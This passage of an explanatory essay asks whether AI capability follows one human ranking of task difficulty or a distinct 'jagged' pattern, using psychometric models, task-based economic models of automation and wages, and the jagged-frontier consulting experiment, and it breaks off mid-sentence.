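# Whether AI Capability Follows One Scale of Task Difficulty or a Pattern of Its Own

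## What it means for abilities to lie on one scale

Economists who study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat the economy's work as a collection of tasks and ask which ones machines can do. Many of their models rank the tasks from easy to hard and describe progress in AI as a cut-off that moves up this scale, with machines doing the work below it and people doing the work above. Critics object that recent AI systems have strengths and weaknesses that no person has. These systems are mainly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues, and agents, which are language models with software tools that let them carry out jobs with many steps. Such a system might pass a university science exam but fail a picture puzzle that most children solve.

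On the single-scale view, one ranking of tasks by difficulty describes well enough what AI can and cannot do. On the distinct-pattern view, AI's strengths and weaknesses differ in kind from people's, so one ranking cannot describe both. Forecasts of which jobs will change, and in what order, depend on which view is closer to the truth.

### Tasks, difficulty and capability profiles

In economics, a task is a unit of work that produces some output, such as issuing an invoice, diagnosing a rash, or calming an angry customer. Economists distinguish tasks from skills, which workers use to perform tasks, and from jobs, which consist of many tasks. The distinction matters when technology changes, because a machine can take over invoicing while the bookkeeper stays employed but does different tasks. Tests of AI systems also consist of tasks, mostly small ones with checkable answers. A standard set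 of these tasks is called a benchmark.

"Difficulty" can mean the share of people who fail at a task, the training they need for it, the time a competent person takes, or the computation a machine needs. These measures often agree, but exceptions are easy to find. Almost any adult can pick out a friend's face in a crowd in a moment and without schooling, though the computation involved is large. Almost no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, yet a pocket calculator can do it with very little computation. A radiologist needs many years of training to read a chest X-ray in minutes, while checking ten thousand addresses against a list takes days but hardly any training. How these four tasks rank therefore depends on the measure chosen.

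Test designers mostly judge a question's difficulty by the share of people who fail it. Classical test theory, the older branch of the statistics of mental testing (psychometrics), records the proportion of respondents who answer a question correctly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that this proportion describes the question for one particular group. Nine in ten nurses may correctly answer a question about drug doses that nine in ten other people get wrong. Difficulty in this sense also has to be measured by collecting answers, because nobody can determine it from the question's wording.

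A capability profile shows how well a person or system does on each of a set of tasks, compared with a reference group. For example, a woman might do better than 80 per cent of adults at vocabulary, 75 per cent at arithmetic and 30 per cent at rotating shapes in her head. Her profile would have a different shape if she were compared with engineers, even though her abilities would be the same. Writers on AI use "jaggedness" to mean the unevenness of an AI system's profile when the reference group is people. A system with a very jagged profile compared with people could have a nearly flat one compared with other AI systems.

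### Nested abilities

Suppose that Ana, Ben and a language model each attempt four tasks, with these invented results.

| | Spelling test | Visual puzzle | Tax form | Science exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ben | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Language model | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The abilities in this table are nested, meaning that whoever passes a task also passes every easier task to its left. The number of tasks each test-taker passed is therefore enough to reconstruct the whole table. This is a strong condition. Four tasks allow 16 patterns of pass and fail, but a fixed ranking permits only five of them. With twenty tasks, it permits 21 patterns out of more than a million.

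Now change two entries in the bottom row, so that the language model fails the puzzle and passes the exam.

| | Spelling test | Visual puzzle | Tax form | Science exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ben | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Language model | pass | **fail** | fail | **pass** |

Reordering the columns does not help. Ben solves the puzzle and fails the exam, so any ranking that fits his results must place the puzzle as easier than the exam. The language model does the reverse, so no ranking fits both. One such crossing, between two test-takers and two tasks, is enough to rule out a common ranking, and a table with no crossings always has a common ranking. The totals are the same as before, with four passes for Ana, three for Ben and two for the language model, so someone who saw only the totals could not tell that no common ranking exists.

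### Chances in place of passes

Real test-takers have good and bad days, and a few crossings will turn up by luck even where one ability really does decide everything. Psychometricians therefore work with chances. An item response model is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the results alone. In its simplest form, with *a* for ability and *d* for difficulty,

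chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88 per cent when it is two units above, and falls to 27 per cent when ability is one unit below.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, with a system's score in place of the chance of success, and adds a slope for each benchmark that multiplies the gap. The steeper the slope, the closer the results come to the clean staircase in the first table. If the slopes differ, a weak system can score higher on benchmark A than on benchmark B while a strong system does the opposite. But the more able system still has the higher expected score on every benchmark. Ben and the language model in the second table break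 that rule, so if their results reflect more than luck, no choice of slopes can make them fit a single scale of ability.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that all the estimated numbers may change with a very different group of people or a different set of questions. Within one group, the method is still useful because it puts test-takers and questions on the same scale, which lets a designer see whether the questions are too easy, too hard, or bunched in one place. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used it on a set of proof tasks for language models. Most of the tasks separated middling systems well, but none did much to separate far weaker ones from each other. That paper acknowledges that the assumption of a single ability never quite holds in practice, so the useful question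 is how much a single ability leaves out. For example, a person's motivation affects the result, and so does a language model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is.

The simplest way to allow a crossing is to add a second ability. Each test-taker then has a visual ability and a scholarly ability, each task has a weight on both, and *a* in the formula becomes the weighted sum. Suppose the puzzle draws only on visual ability and the exam only on scholarly ability, each with a difficulty of 2. Ben has a visual ability of 4 and a scholarly ability of 0, and the language model has the reverse. Ben's chance of success is then 88 per cent at the puzzle and 12 per cent at the exam, and the language model's chances are 12 and 88 per cent. The one-ability formula, fitted to the same four numbers, has to give both test-takers equal ability and both tasks equal difficulty,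 so it predicts 50 per cent in every case. With two abilities, there is also no general answer to who is more able, because it depends on the task.

When abilities are combined in a weighted sum, plenty of one can make up for a lack of another. *General Scales* calls such abilities compensatory, and those that cannot be traded this way non-compensatory. For example, a brilliant lawyer who knows no Hungarian cannot translate a Hungarian contract. One way to model this is to multiply the chances of getting each part right. With a 95 per cent chance of getting the law right and a 5 per cent chance of getting the language right, the chance of getting the contract right is below 5 per cent. A single weak ability can therefore make failure likely however strong the others are, which matters a good deal for systems with uneven abilities.

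### How human skills are spread

People's abilities fit one scale loosely. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found in each a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind much of the correlation between different tests. It accounted for around 40 per cent of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more. *Pathfinder* (Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of over 460 datasets in which the average correlation between diverse tests was about 0.30 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and the general factor again accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance.

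The 40 per cent figure depends on how many tests are included. If every pair of tests correlates at exactly 0.30, the first component accounts for 40 per cent of the variance with seven tests and about 34 per cent with twenty. Comparisons between people and AI systems that rest on this figure should use similar numbers of tests.

If two tests correlate at 0.30 and scores follow the usual bell curve, two people picked at random will each beat the other on one of the tests about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated tests. So human abilities are not nested either, and the crossing between Ben and the language model could have occurred between Ben and his sister. Defenders of a single scale can therefore only mean it as an approximation, which one crossing does not refute. Critics have to show that the crossings between people and AI are larger than those among people,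 or follow a different pattern.

Deary and colleagues describe a hierarchy of abilities, with individual tests at the bottom, domains such as memory and reasoning in the middle, and the general factor on top. Tests of memory correlate more strongly with other tests of memory than with tests of speed. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) pooled 47,231 correlations from the manuals of 122 test batteries. Every average correlation between kinds of ability was positive, and most were at least 0.30. Tests of each of the eight broad mental abilities correlated most strongly with other tests of the same ability. Mathematical skills correlated much more strongly with the ability to reason about new problems (0.52 on average) than with visual processing (0.30).

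Averages like these hide some variation in the correlations. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, examined the archive of intelligence-test data behind much of this research and often found low, zero or negative correlations among items that otherwise tend to correlate positively. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* uses this spread to suggest that people differ in more than general ability. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that abilities left after statisticians remove the general factor still help to predict results at school and at work.

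People add to the differences by specialising. A surgeon and a violin maker may have had similar test scores at eighteen, but by forty neither can do the other's work. Labour economists have long used models in which workers differ in several skills, such as manual, cognitive and social skill, and output depends on how well a worker's mix of skills suits the task. If AI adds anything new to these models, it would be a worker whose mix falls outside the human range.

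### Three claims that the dispute runs together

When someone says that AI capability lies on one scale, they may be making any of three claims:

- (a) AI systems can be ranked against one another on one scale.
- (b) That scale orders tasks as human difficulty does.
- (c) The order stays fixed as AI improves.

Decent evidence supports something like (a). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a general factor that explained 90 per cent of the variance across five benchmarks, far above the human figure, though with only 19 language models. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, the overall ranking of systems held on most subsets of the tasks, though individual systems stood out on particular ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro on lateral thinking, for instance). *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026)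 gives the possible explanation that language models share one basic training objective, predicting text from the internet, and that its influence may outweigh their differences.

None of this bears on (b), because results from AI systems alone don't show what people find hard. Each group's results can be perfectly nested even if the two groups disagree about which tasks are harder, as in one last invented table.

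| | Spelling test | Visual puzzle | Tax form | Science exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Person 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Person 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| System 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| System 2 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| System 3 | pass | fail | pass | pass |

For the people, the order from easy to hard is spelling, puzzle, tax form, exam. For the systems, it is spelling, exam, tax form, puzzle. An analyst with only the systems' results would find a single dimension and rank the systems correctly. But if she assumed that the tasks had the same order of difficulty as they do for people, she would expect the successor to System 1 to solve the puzzle, when it actually passes the exam. If she pooled all six rows, the puzzle, tax form and exam would appear equally hard, with two passes each, even though they differ in difficulty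 within both groups.

Test publishers see a milder form of this problem, called differential item functioning, when they compare groups of people. Two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of answering the same question correctly. Publishers usually review the question and may drop it. Forecasters of automation can't drop a task in the same way, because somebody has to do the work. Claim (b) can also hold to different degrees. The two orders might agree on most tasks and differ on a few, in which case the importance of the failure depends on which tasks those are and how much of the economy's work they make up.

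If every AI system, past and future, fit one strict order of tasks, claim (c) would be true, because an order that fits all systems cannot change. But the evidence for (a) comes from existing systems, and (c) is a prediction about future ones. A developer who notices that System 3 fails visual puzzles can train the next system on a great many of them, and that system may solve puzzles before it can reliably fill in a tax form. The systems within each generation might still share one order.

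A forecaster who accepts (a) and (c) but not (b) can still predict the order in which AI will become able to do tasks. She has to base that order on the past performance of AI systems rather than on human wages, years of schooling or exam pass rates. Without (c), that record goes out of date quickly, and she needs an explanation of why certain tasks are hard for AI.

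## Economic models that rank tasks from easy to hard

A task-based model divides the economy's work into tasks. A threshold model is a task-based model in which the tasks have a fixed order and progress in AI only moves the cut-off. Most of these models rank tasks by how well machines do them compared with people, which is much easier to defend than the ranking by human difficulty that a few of them use.

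### Where the cut-off comes from

Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) studies inventions that save labour but need more capital, such as machines and buildings. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces the foundations of the task-based model to that paper. In Zeira's model, output comes from a continuous range of product lines, which are much like tasks, and the economy grows as inventions move product lines from labour to capital. Zeira found that only countries with high productivity adopt such inventions, because wages elsewhere are too low for the machines to be worth their price.

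The reasoning behind that result also gives the cut-off. Suppose an hour of labour costs $30, an hour of machine time costs $10, and workers and machines produce these invented amounts.

| Task | Worker's output per hour | Machine's output per hour | Machine's output divided by worker's | Labour cost per unit | Machine cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 20 | 400 | 20 | $1.50 | $0.03 |
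| Reading X-rays | 4 | 8 | 2 | $7.50 | $1.25 |
| Drafting contracts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| Clearing tables | 30 | 3 | 0.1 | $1.00 | $3.33 |

Write *w* for the hourly wage, *R* for the hourly cost of a machine, and *a*L(*i*) and *a*K(*i*) for what a worker and a machine produce in an hour at task *i*. A unit costs *w*/*a*L(*i*) by hand and *R*/*a*K(*i*) by machine, so the machine is cheaper when

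*a*K(*i*) / *a*L(*i*) > *R* / *w*

The right-hand side is the same for every task, here one third. When the tasks are sorted by the ratio on the left, the machine does every task above one third and people do the rest.

In the table, the machine gets the contracts even though a worker drafts them twice as fast. This is because human time is expensive and the machine has a comparative advantage in drafting them, meaning that its disadvantage relative to the worker is smaller at contracts than at clearing tables. In a country where an hour of labour costs only $15, a contract costs $15 by hand and $20 by machine, so lawyers keep the work, as Zeira's result implies.

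This calculation does not take into account how hard a task is for humans. Clearing tables is the easiest of the four tasks for most people, but it is the last to be automated. An economist who uses a threshold model can therefore accept that an AI system passes a science exam and fails a children's puzzle, because the puzzle comes later in the model's ranking.

An order of this kind also exists at any moment, however odd the machine's abilities are. With one kind of machine and one kind of labour, each task has one ratio, so the tasks can be sorted by it. Drawing a cut-off through today's tasks therefore assumes almost nothing about AI. But threshold models also need claim (c), that the order stays fixed as AI improves, and this is a strong assumption. If next year's machine is four times as productive at everything, all the ratios rise fourfold, their order stays the same, and the machine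 takes over clearing tables as well. If engineers instead build a better robot hand, the machine might clear 30 tables an hour while drafting contracts no faster than before. Clearing tables would then have a ratio of 1 and overtake drafting contracts. There would still be a cut-off, but on a different ranking, which threshold models rule out.

Acemoglu and Restrepo made the assumption explicit in their 2018 paper *The Race between Man and Machine*, which became the standard version of the model. They number tasks so that labour's productivity relative to machines rises with the number. Technology limits how far up the ranking machines can go, and relative costs limit how far up firms want to use them. Machines do the tasks below the lower of these two limits, so when labour is cheap, firms may not automate a task even after an invention makes it possible. New tasks enter at the top of the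 ranking, where labour has its greatest advantage. As Acemoglu and colleagues explain, this lets the model economy grow steadily if new tasks make up for those that workers lose.

This requires claim (c) and a version of claim (a), that AI systems can be ranked against one another, because each generation of machines can do everything earlier ones could. It does not require claim (b), that the ranking follows how hard tasks are for humans.

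Human difficulty matters once workers differ. A lawyer and a cleaner have different outputs per hour, so comparing the machine with each of them can rank tasks in two different orders. Acemoglu and Autor avoided this in a 2011 model with workers of low, middle and high skill by assuming that more skilled workers have a comparative advantage in more complex tasks. Autor (2026) still uses a "single index task model" as the baseline for teaching in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. But machines need not start at the bottom of such an index. Computers mostly took over routine work that programmers could write down as rules, and middle-skill workers had done much of it. So economists were already using a human order and a machine order that disagreed well before language models arrived.

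### Tasks ranked by the computing power they need

Most task-based models describe economies in which plenty of human work remains. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform all the tasks that humans can. They divide work into very small pieces. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are confused. Each piece has a level of complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do it.

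Korinek and Suh say explicitly that the amount of computation a task requires often differs starkly from its difficulty for humans. An addition takes a computer one operation, whereas the brain may use the equivalent of billions. The basic version of their model therefore does not use claim (b), and neither does the Acemoglu and Restrepo model.

An "automation index" marks the most complex task that machines can do, and it grows exponentially, as computing power has. A unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally productive on tasks below the index, while only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, meaning that a lot of one cannot easily make up for too little of another.

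Suppose an economy has as much capital as labour, in these units. When machines can do a fifth of the tasks, all the capital crowds into that fifth and the workers are thinly spread over the rest. Labour is scarce and earns more than capital. When machines can do half of the tasks, the two are spread equally thickly and the advantage is gone. From then on, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital, even though people are still indispensable for many tasks. In general, labour loses its scarcity when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

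*K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, that is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

As automation advances, wages rise before they fall. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the remaining human work, but it also leaves workers with fewer tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and strongly complementary tasks, total wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

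These figures assume a constant stock of capital. In reality, automation raises the return on investment, so people invest more and labour becomes scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. How fast automation proceeds depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity.

One possibility is that complexity has no upper limit and the number of tasks falls slowly as complexity rises. If every tenfold increase in the index leaves people half of their remaining tasks, and the index grows exponentially at a steady rate, the human share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage each year and never reaches zero. If every tenfold increase leaves only a tenth, there are far fewer highly complex tasks, and the human share shrinks more than three times as fast.

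With the values that Korinek and Suh choose for saving, depreciation and other parameters, their formulas give two turning points for this constant percentage. Up to 9 per cent a year, faster automation raises long-run wage growth. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep up, and wages collapse to the return on capital. At the first turning point wages would grow by 18 per cent a year, so these numbers are better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast.

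If task complexity instead has an upper limit, perhaps because the human brain can only do so much computation, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How complex the tasks are | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit; the human share shrinks by 1 per cent a year | Grow by about 2 per cent a year |
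| Baseline AGI | Machines reach the upper limit after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines reach the upper limit after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon within reach, plus a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the scenarios and identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between them. That distribution is an assumption; for instance, the dates of 5 and 20 years come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

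Other assumptions can also affect wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even with an endless supply of human tasks. If machines also speed up research, wages can recover.

In the basic model, all tasks count equally in output, so wages depend on how many tasks machines can do, not on which ones. Reshuffling the ranking at random every year would not change wages as long as machines could still do the same share of tasks. The objection that AI is strong and weak in unexpected places therefore doesn't affect the paper's main results about wages.

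It does affect the step before them, which derives the share of tasks from growth in computing power. That step depends on claim (a), because a single quantity has to separate weaker systems from stronger ones. It also depends on claim (c). If a new algorithm cuts the computation needed to plan delivery routes to a thousandth and helps with nothing else, route planning moves far down the ranking. Korinek and Suh count better algorithms as part of the growth in AI capabilities, but the order stays the same only if those algorithms help with all tasks about equally.

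In practice, it is also hard to estimate how much computation a task would take if no machine can yet do it. Forecasters often substitute something they can measure, such as human working time, which the research organisation METR uses for its "time horizon" (the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability). Making that substitution in this model reintroduces claim (b).

Korinek and Suh's basic model does not need human and machine difficulty to match, but their extension with workers of different skill does. In the extension, each worker has a maximum level of task complexity, and machines can fully replace the worker once the automation index passes that level. A shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital. This requires human skill to follow the same scale as machine computation. But on that scale, walking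 over uneven ground is far more complex than adding up a spreadsheet, and since nearly everyone can walk over uneven ground, nearly all workers would be near the top. The extension makes more sense if complexity means how hard people find a task, but then it has to assume that the same tasks are hard for machines.

### People and AI on one scale of knowledge

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, assume claim (b). In their model, people do knowledge work, such as handling customer support or drafting contracts, and each piece of work poses a problem whose difficulty is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each person has a level of knowledge on the same scale and solves a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Someone with knowledge of 0.6 therefore solves the easiest 60 per cent of problems and none of the rest. Abilities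 are nested, meaning that a more knowledgeable person can solve every problem a less knowledgeable one can. An AI system's knowledge is also a single number on this scale.

People who get stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, but answering takes up that person's time. Suppose each answer takes half as long as a worker spends on one problem. Workers with knowledge of 0.6 get stuck on 40 per cent of problems, so one expert can support five of them. If their knowledge is 0.8, she can support ten. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people ("workers") and have the most knowledgeable ("solvers") deal with the exceptions.

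Ide and Talamàs then let firms rent as many copies of an AI system as they like, all with the same knowledge. They call the AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was previously a worker, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was previously a solver. An autonomous AI can do the work itself or give advice, while a non-autonomous one can only give advice.

The paper illustrates the results with knowledge distributed uniformly across the population, questions that each take half a unit of time, and AI knowledge of 0.425 (basic) or 0.85 (advanced). With these settings, the model's equations give the following wages, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

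| | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic autonomous AI | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced autonomous AI | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Basic non-autonomous AI | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced non-autonomous AI | 0.85 | 1.24 |

A basic autonomous AI hurts people at the bottom by competing with them for routine work and by drawing the best solvers away to supervise AI workers, so a person who gets stuck has to ask someone less knowledgeable than before. Some former workers move up into problem-solving. An advanced autonomous AI instead moves people from problem-solving into routine work. Those at the bottom now gain because expert help has become cheap. With these settings, they are better off once the AI's knowledge passes about 0.71.

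The people who always lose from autonomous AI are those who know exactly as much as it does, because firms can rent a perfect substitute for them. The most knowledgeable people gain, provided that asking for help doesn't take too much time and the AI can't solve every problem itself.

A non-autonomous AI reverses much of this. It advises the least knowledgeable people without competing for their work, so they do better than under autonomous AI. The most knowledgeable do worse, because it competes with them in giving advice and doesn't help them with routine work. Total output is also lower, because some computing power is idle.

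Ide and Talamàs use the contrast between AI advisers and AI co-workers to explain findings that seem to disagree. Several experiments with AI assistants found that the least skilled workers gained the most, but employers advertised fewer white-collar jobs requiring little knowledge after ChatGPT was released. The experiments tested AI that advises, while employers may be treating AI more as a basic co-worker.

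At least two of the model's conclusions depend on claim (b). Suppose a person can solve 60 out of 100 problems and an AI system can solve 40. If their abilities are nested, the AI solves only problems that she can already solve, so its advice cannot help her. If the AI's successes are instead spread evenly over all 100 problems, it solves 16 of the 40 she cannot solve, and together they solve 76. The less knowledgeable party can then usefully advise the more knowledgeable one, which the model rules out. A person and an AI system that each solve 60 per cent of the problems would also no longer be perfect substitutes, so the result about who always loses would not follow. Ide and Talamàs have also built a version with two dimensions of knowledge that allows such differences.

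Their use of claim (a) is less obvious. The main model contains only one AI system because, they argue, firms can run any system on rented computers and will choose the best. Weaker systems stay in use only if they need much less computing power. This argument assumes that AI systems fall on one scale. If one system were better at contracts and another at customer support, firms would use both.

The model's results don't depend on claim (c) as long as they describe an economy with AI of a given level. But anyone who treats basic and advanced AI as two stages of the same technology, with the losses at the bottom first and the gains later, is assuming that AI improves by moving up a fixed scale.

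### Why economists keep the single ranking

Economists rank tasks this way partly because it makes their models tractable. A ranking reduces the whole state of technology to one number, which leaves economists free to work on other questions. Ide and Talamàs, for example, can work out who does which job, who advises whom and what everyone earns. Every model leaves things out, so tractability is a reasonable answer to the complaint that real tasks differ in many ways, but not to evidence that the missing dimensions would change the results. Korinek and Suh acknowledge that workers differ along many dimensions but use one for simplicity. In his slides, Autor calls Ide and Talamàs's model "formally elegant" but "profoundly reductive".

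A fixed ranking can also make clear predictions. If machines now do tasks 1 to 50, they should not take over task 80 while people are still better at task 60, and a single well-documented exception would count against the ranking. The claim that AI is uneven does not, by itself, rule out any such result. Economists who say in advance where each task ranks can therefore answer the criticism that rankings are empty because anyone can sort tasks after the event. Korinek and Suh mostly don't do this in their scenarios. *The Economics of Transformative AI* instead presents the scenarios as a way for governments and companies to test their plans against several futures without relying on any one of them, which answers the objection that nobody knows how complex the remaining tasks are.

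Korinek and Suh are mainly interested in what happens close to full automation, so the reason for ranking tasks on one scale that best suits their question is about the long run. If machines end up doing everything, they will do both the science exam and the children's puzzle, and today's uneven abilities will have affected only the path to that point. This is a strong reply to critics who point to some absurd failure of a current system. It is much less useful to someone choosing a career, who needs to know what happens along the way.

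Jones and Tonetti (2026) study growth in an economy where tasks are complements, so the least productive tasks limit total output. In Autor's summary of their scenarios, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. If some tasks permanently need people, growth falls back to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work, and almost all income goes to labour. The outcome depends on the last few tasks, and the order in which AI mastered the earlier ones may be of little use in predicting whether it will master these.

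### Models that leave the order open

Some task-based models don't need to rank tasks by difficulty. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving in those tasks. If AI affected tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP and cut their cost by 20 per cent, productivity would rise by about 1 per cent. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard the tasks are for people or machines, so it doesn't require any of the three claims to be true. The paper does separately distinguish tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard.

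Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks AI will affect by combining two estimates: that about 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI, and that 23 per cent of those are worth automating. The result is about 5 per cent of all tasks, which, according to MIT Sloan, implies that AI will raise US GDP by only around 1 per cent over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, but this objection does not concern the order of tasks from easy to hard.

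Jones and Tonetti's study of past growth also uses the share of tasks that are automated. They calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, essentially all the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because faster machines are of limited use when slow human work limits output. By the same logic, infinitely productive software would add only about 2 per cent to GDP, because software makes up about 2 per cent of it.

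A more general approach keeps the individual tasks but drops the fixed ranking. Acemoglu and colleagues use a model, published by Acemoglu and Restrepo in 2022, in which many groups of workers can have any pattern of comparative advantage. Its equations remain manageable, which weakens the argument that economists need a single ranking to keep their models tractable. They applied the model to 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016 and found that when a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12 per cent relative to other groups.

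The researchers could measure those losses because they had already happened. To predict future effects, a model that doesn't rank tasks by difficulty needs a list of affected tasks from another source, and it can't be used to extend that list as AI improves. The exposure estimate behind Acemoglu's 5 per cent dates from 2023, and the formula can't be used to work out which tasks AI systems have become able to do since then.

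## The case that AI's strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern

To extend a list of tasks AI can do, economists need a theory of which tasks come next. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham complains that hardly any such theories exist. Researchers collect plenty of data on AI's test scores, how much it speeds up workers, who uses it and for what, and hiring and wages. He compares this to collecting COVID samples without asking how epidemics develop or who is most at risk. AI changes too fast to forecast from old data alone, and anyone who forecasts without stating a theory is still relying on one.

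People can easily assume a single ranking of tasks without saying so. In separate notes from 2025 on economics and transformative AI (AI that would change the whole economy), Cunningham wrote that economists have no standard model of AI and that Ide and Talamàs put all knowledge on one dimension. He considers it an open question how AI's abilities differ from people's, and thinks most of the economic answers depend on it. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham 2026) offers a partial answer based on the knowledge recorded in training data.

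The economists Ide and Talamàs built the one-dimensional model and have also made the most explicit criticism of it. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), they credit such models with clarifying how knowledge and communication affect pay, but call them "ill-suited" to AI as uneven as today's. In their new model, each problem is difficult in two dimensions, and a person or machine needs enough knowledge in both to solve it. AI knows more than people in one dimension and less in the other.

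Suppose that each problem has two unrelated difficulties, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that solving it takes enough knowledge to meet both. A person with knowledge of 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on the second solves 48 per cent of the problems. An AI system with 0.9 and 0.4 solves only 36 per cent, but the person can't solve a third of those.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

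The idea long predates language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking feel effortless to people because they evolved over many millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and still takes effort.

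The distinct-pattern view does not require that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa, which is how Moravec's paradox is often interpreted. If that were true, forecasting would be simple, because economists could reverse the human ranking of task difficulty.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the claim, that it doesn't predict which problems AI will find hard, and that it describes what AI researchers consider worth working on. An invented example shows how their choices could create the paradox. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. But researchers have little reason to discuss the tasks that are easy for both, and they may put off those that are hard for both. In the 50 tasks that remain,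 everything easy for people is hard for machines, and everything hard for people is easy for machines.

The evolutionary explanation has problems too. *On Jaggedness* (2026) points out that AI has steadily caught up with people at recognising faces, producing language and understanding other minds, all of which evolution presumably rewarded. But the distinct-pattern view could be true even if the paradox is false. In the example with 100 tasks, the paradox is false, but a forecaster who relied on human difficulty would still do no better than chance.

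The current name for the pattern comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2023. They randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), or with GPT-4 and some training in using it. About half of them developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more of the tasks, worked 25 per cent faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better.

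The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes with details that changed the meaning of the figures. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". One of them later explained in *The Shape of AI* that the term refers to work that AI does very well or very badly in ways that don't fit people's intuitions about difficulty.

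The experiment shows that trained professionals could not reliably tell when to distrust GPT-4. It doesn't show how common tasks that GPT-4 gets wrong are, because the researchers had looked for one. The 19-point fall also depends on how readily the consultants accepted GPT-4's advice, so it doesn't measure GPT-4's ability alone.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) attribute mistakes like these to the single-scale view. They suggest that people judge AI with an "Ability Model", which ranks tasks by how hard they are for humans and is much like the simplest item response model. They tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school study. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how many people failed a problem. Participants nevertheless expected it to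 do much worse on the problems that people find hard.

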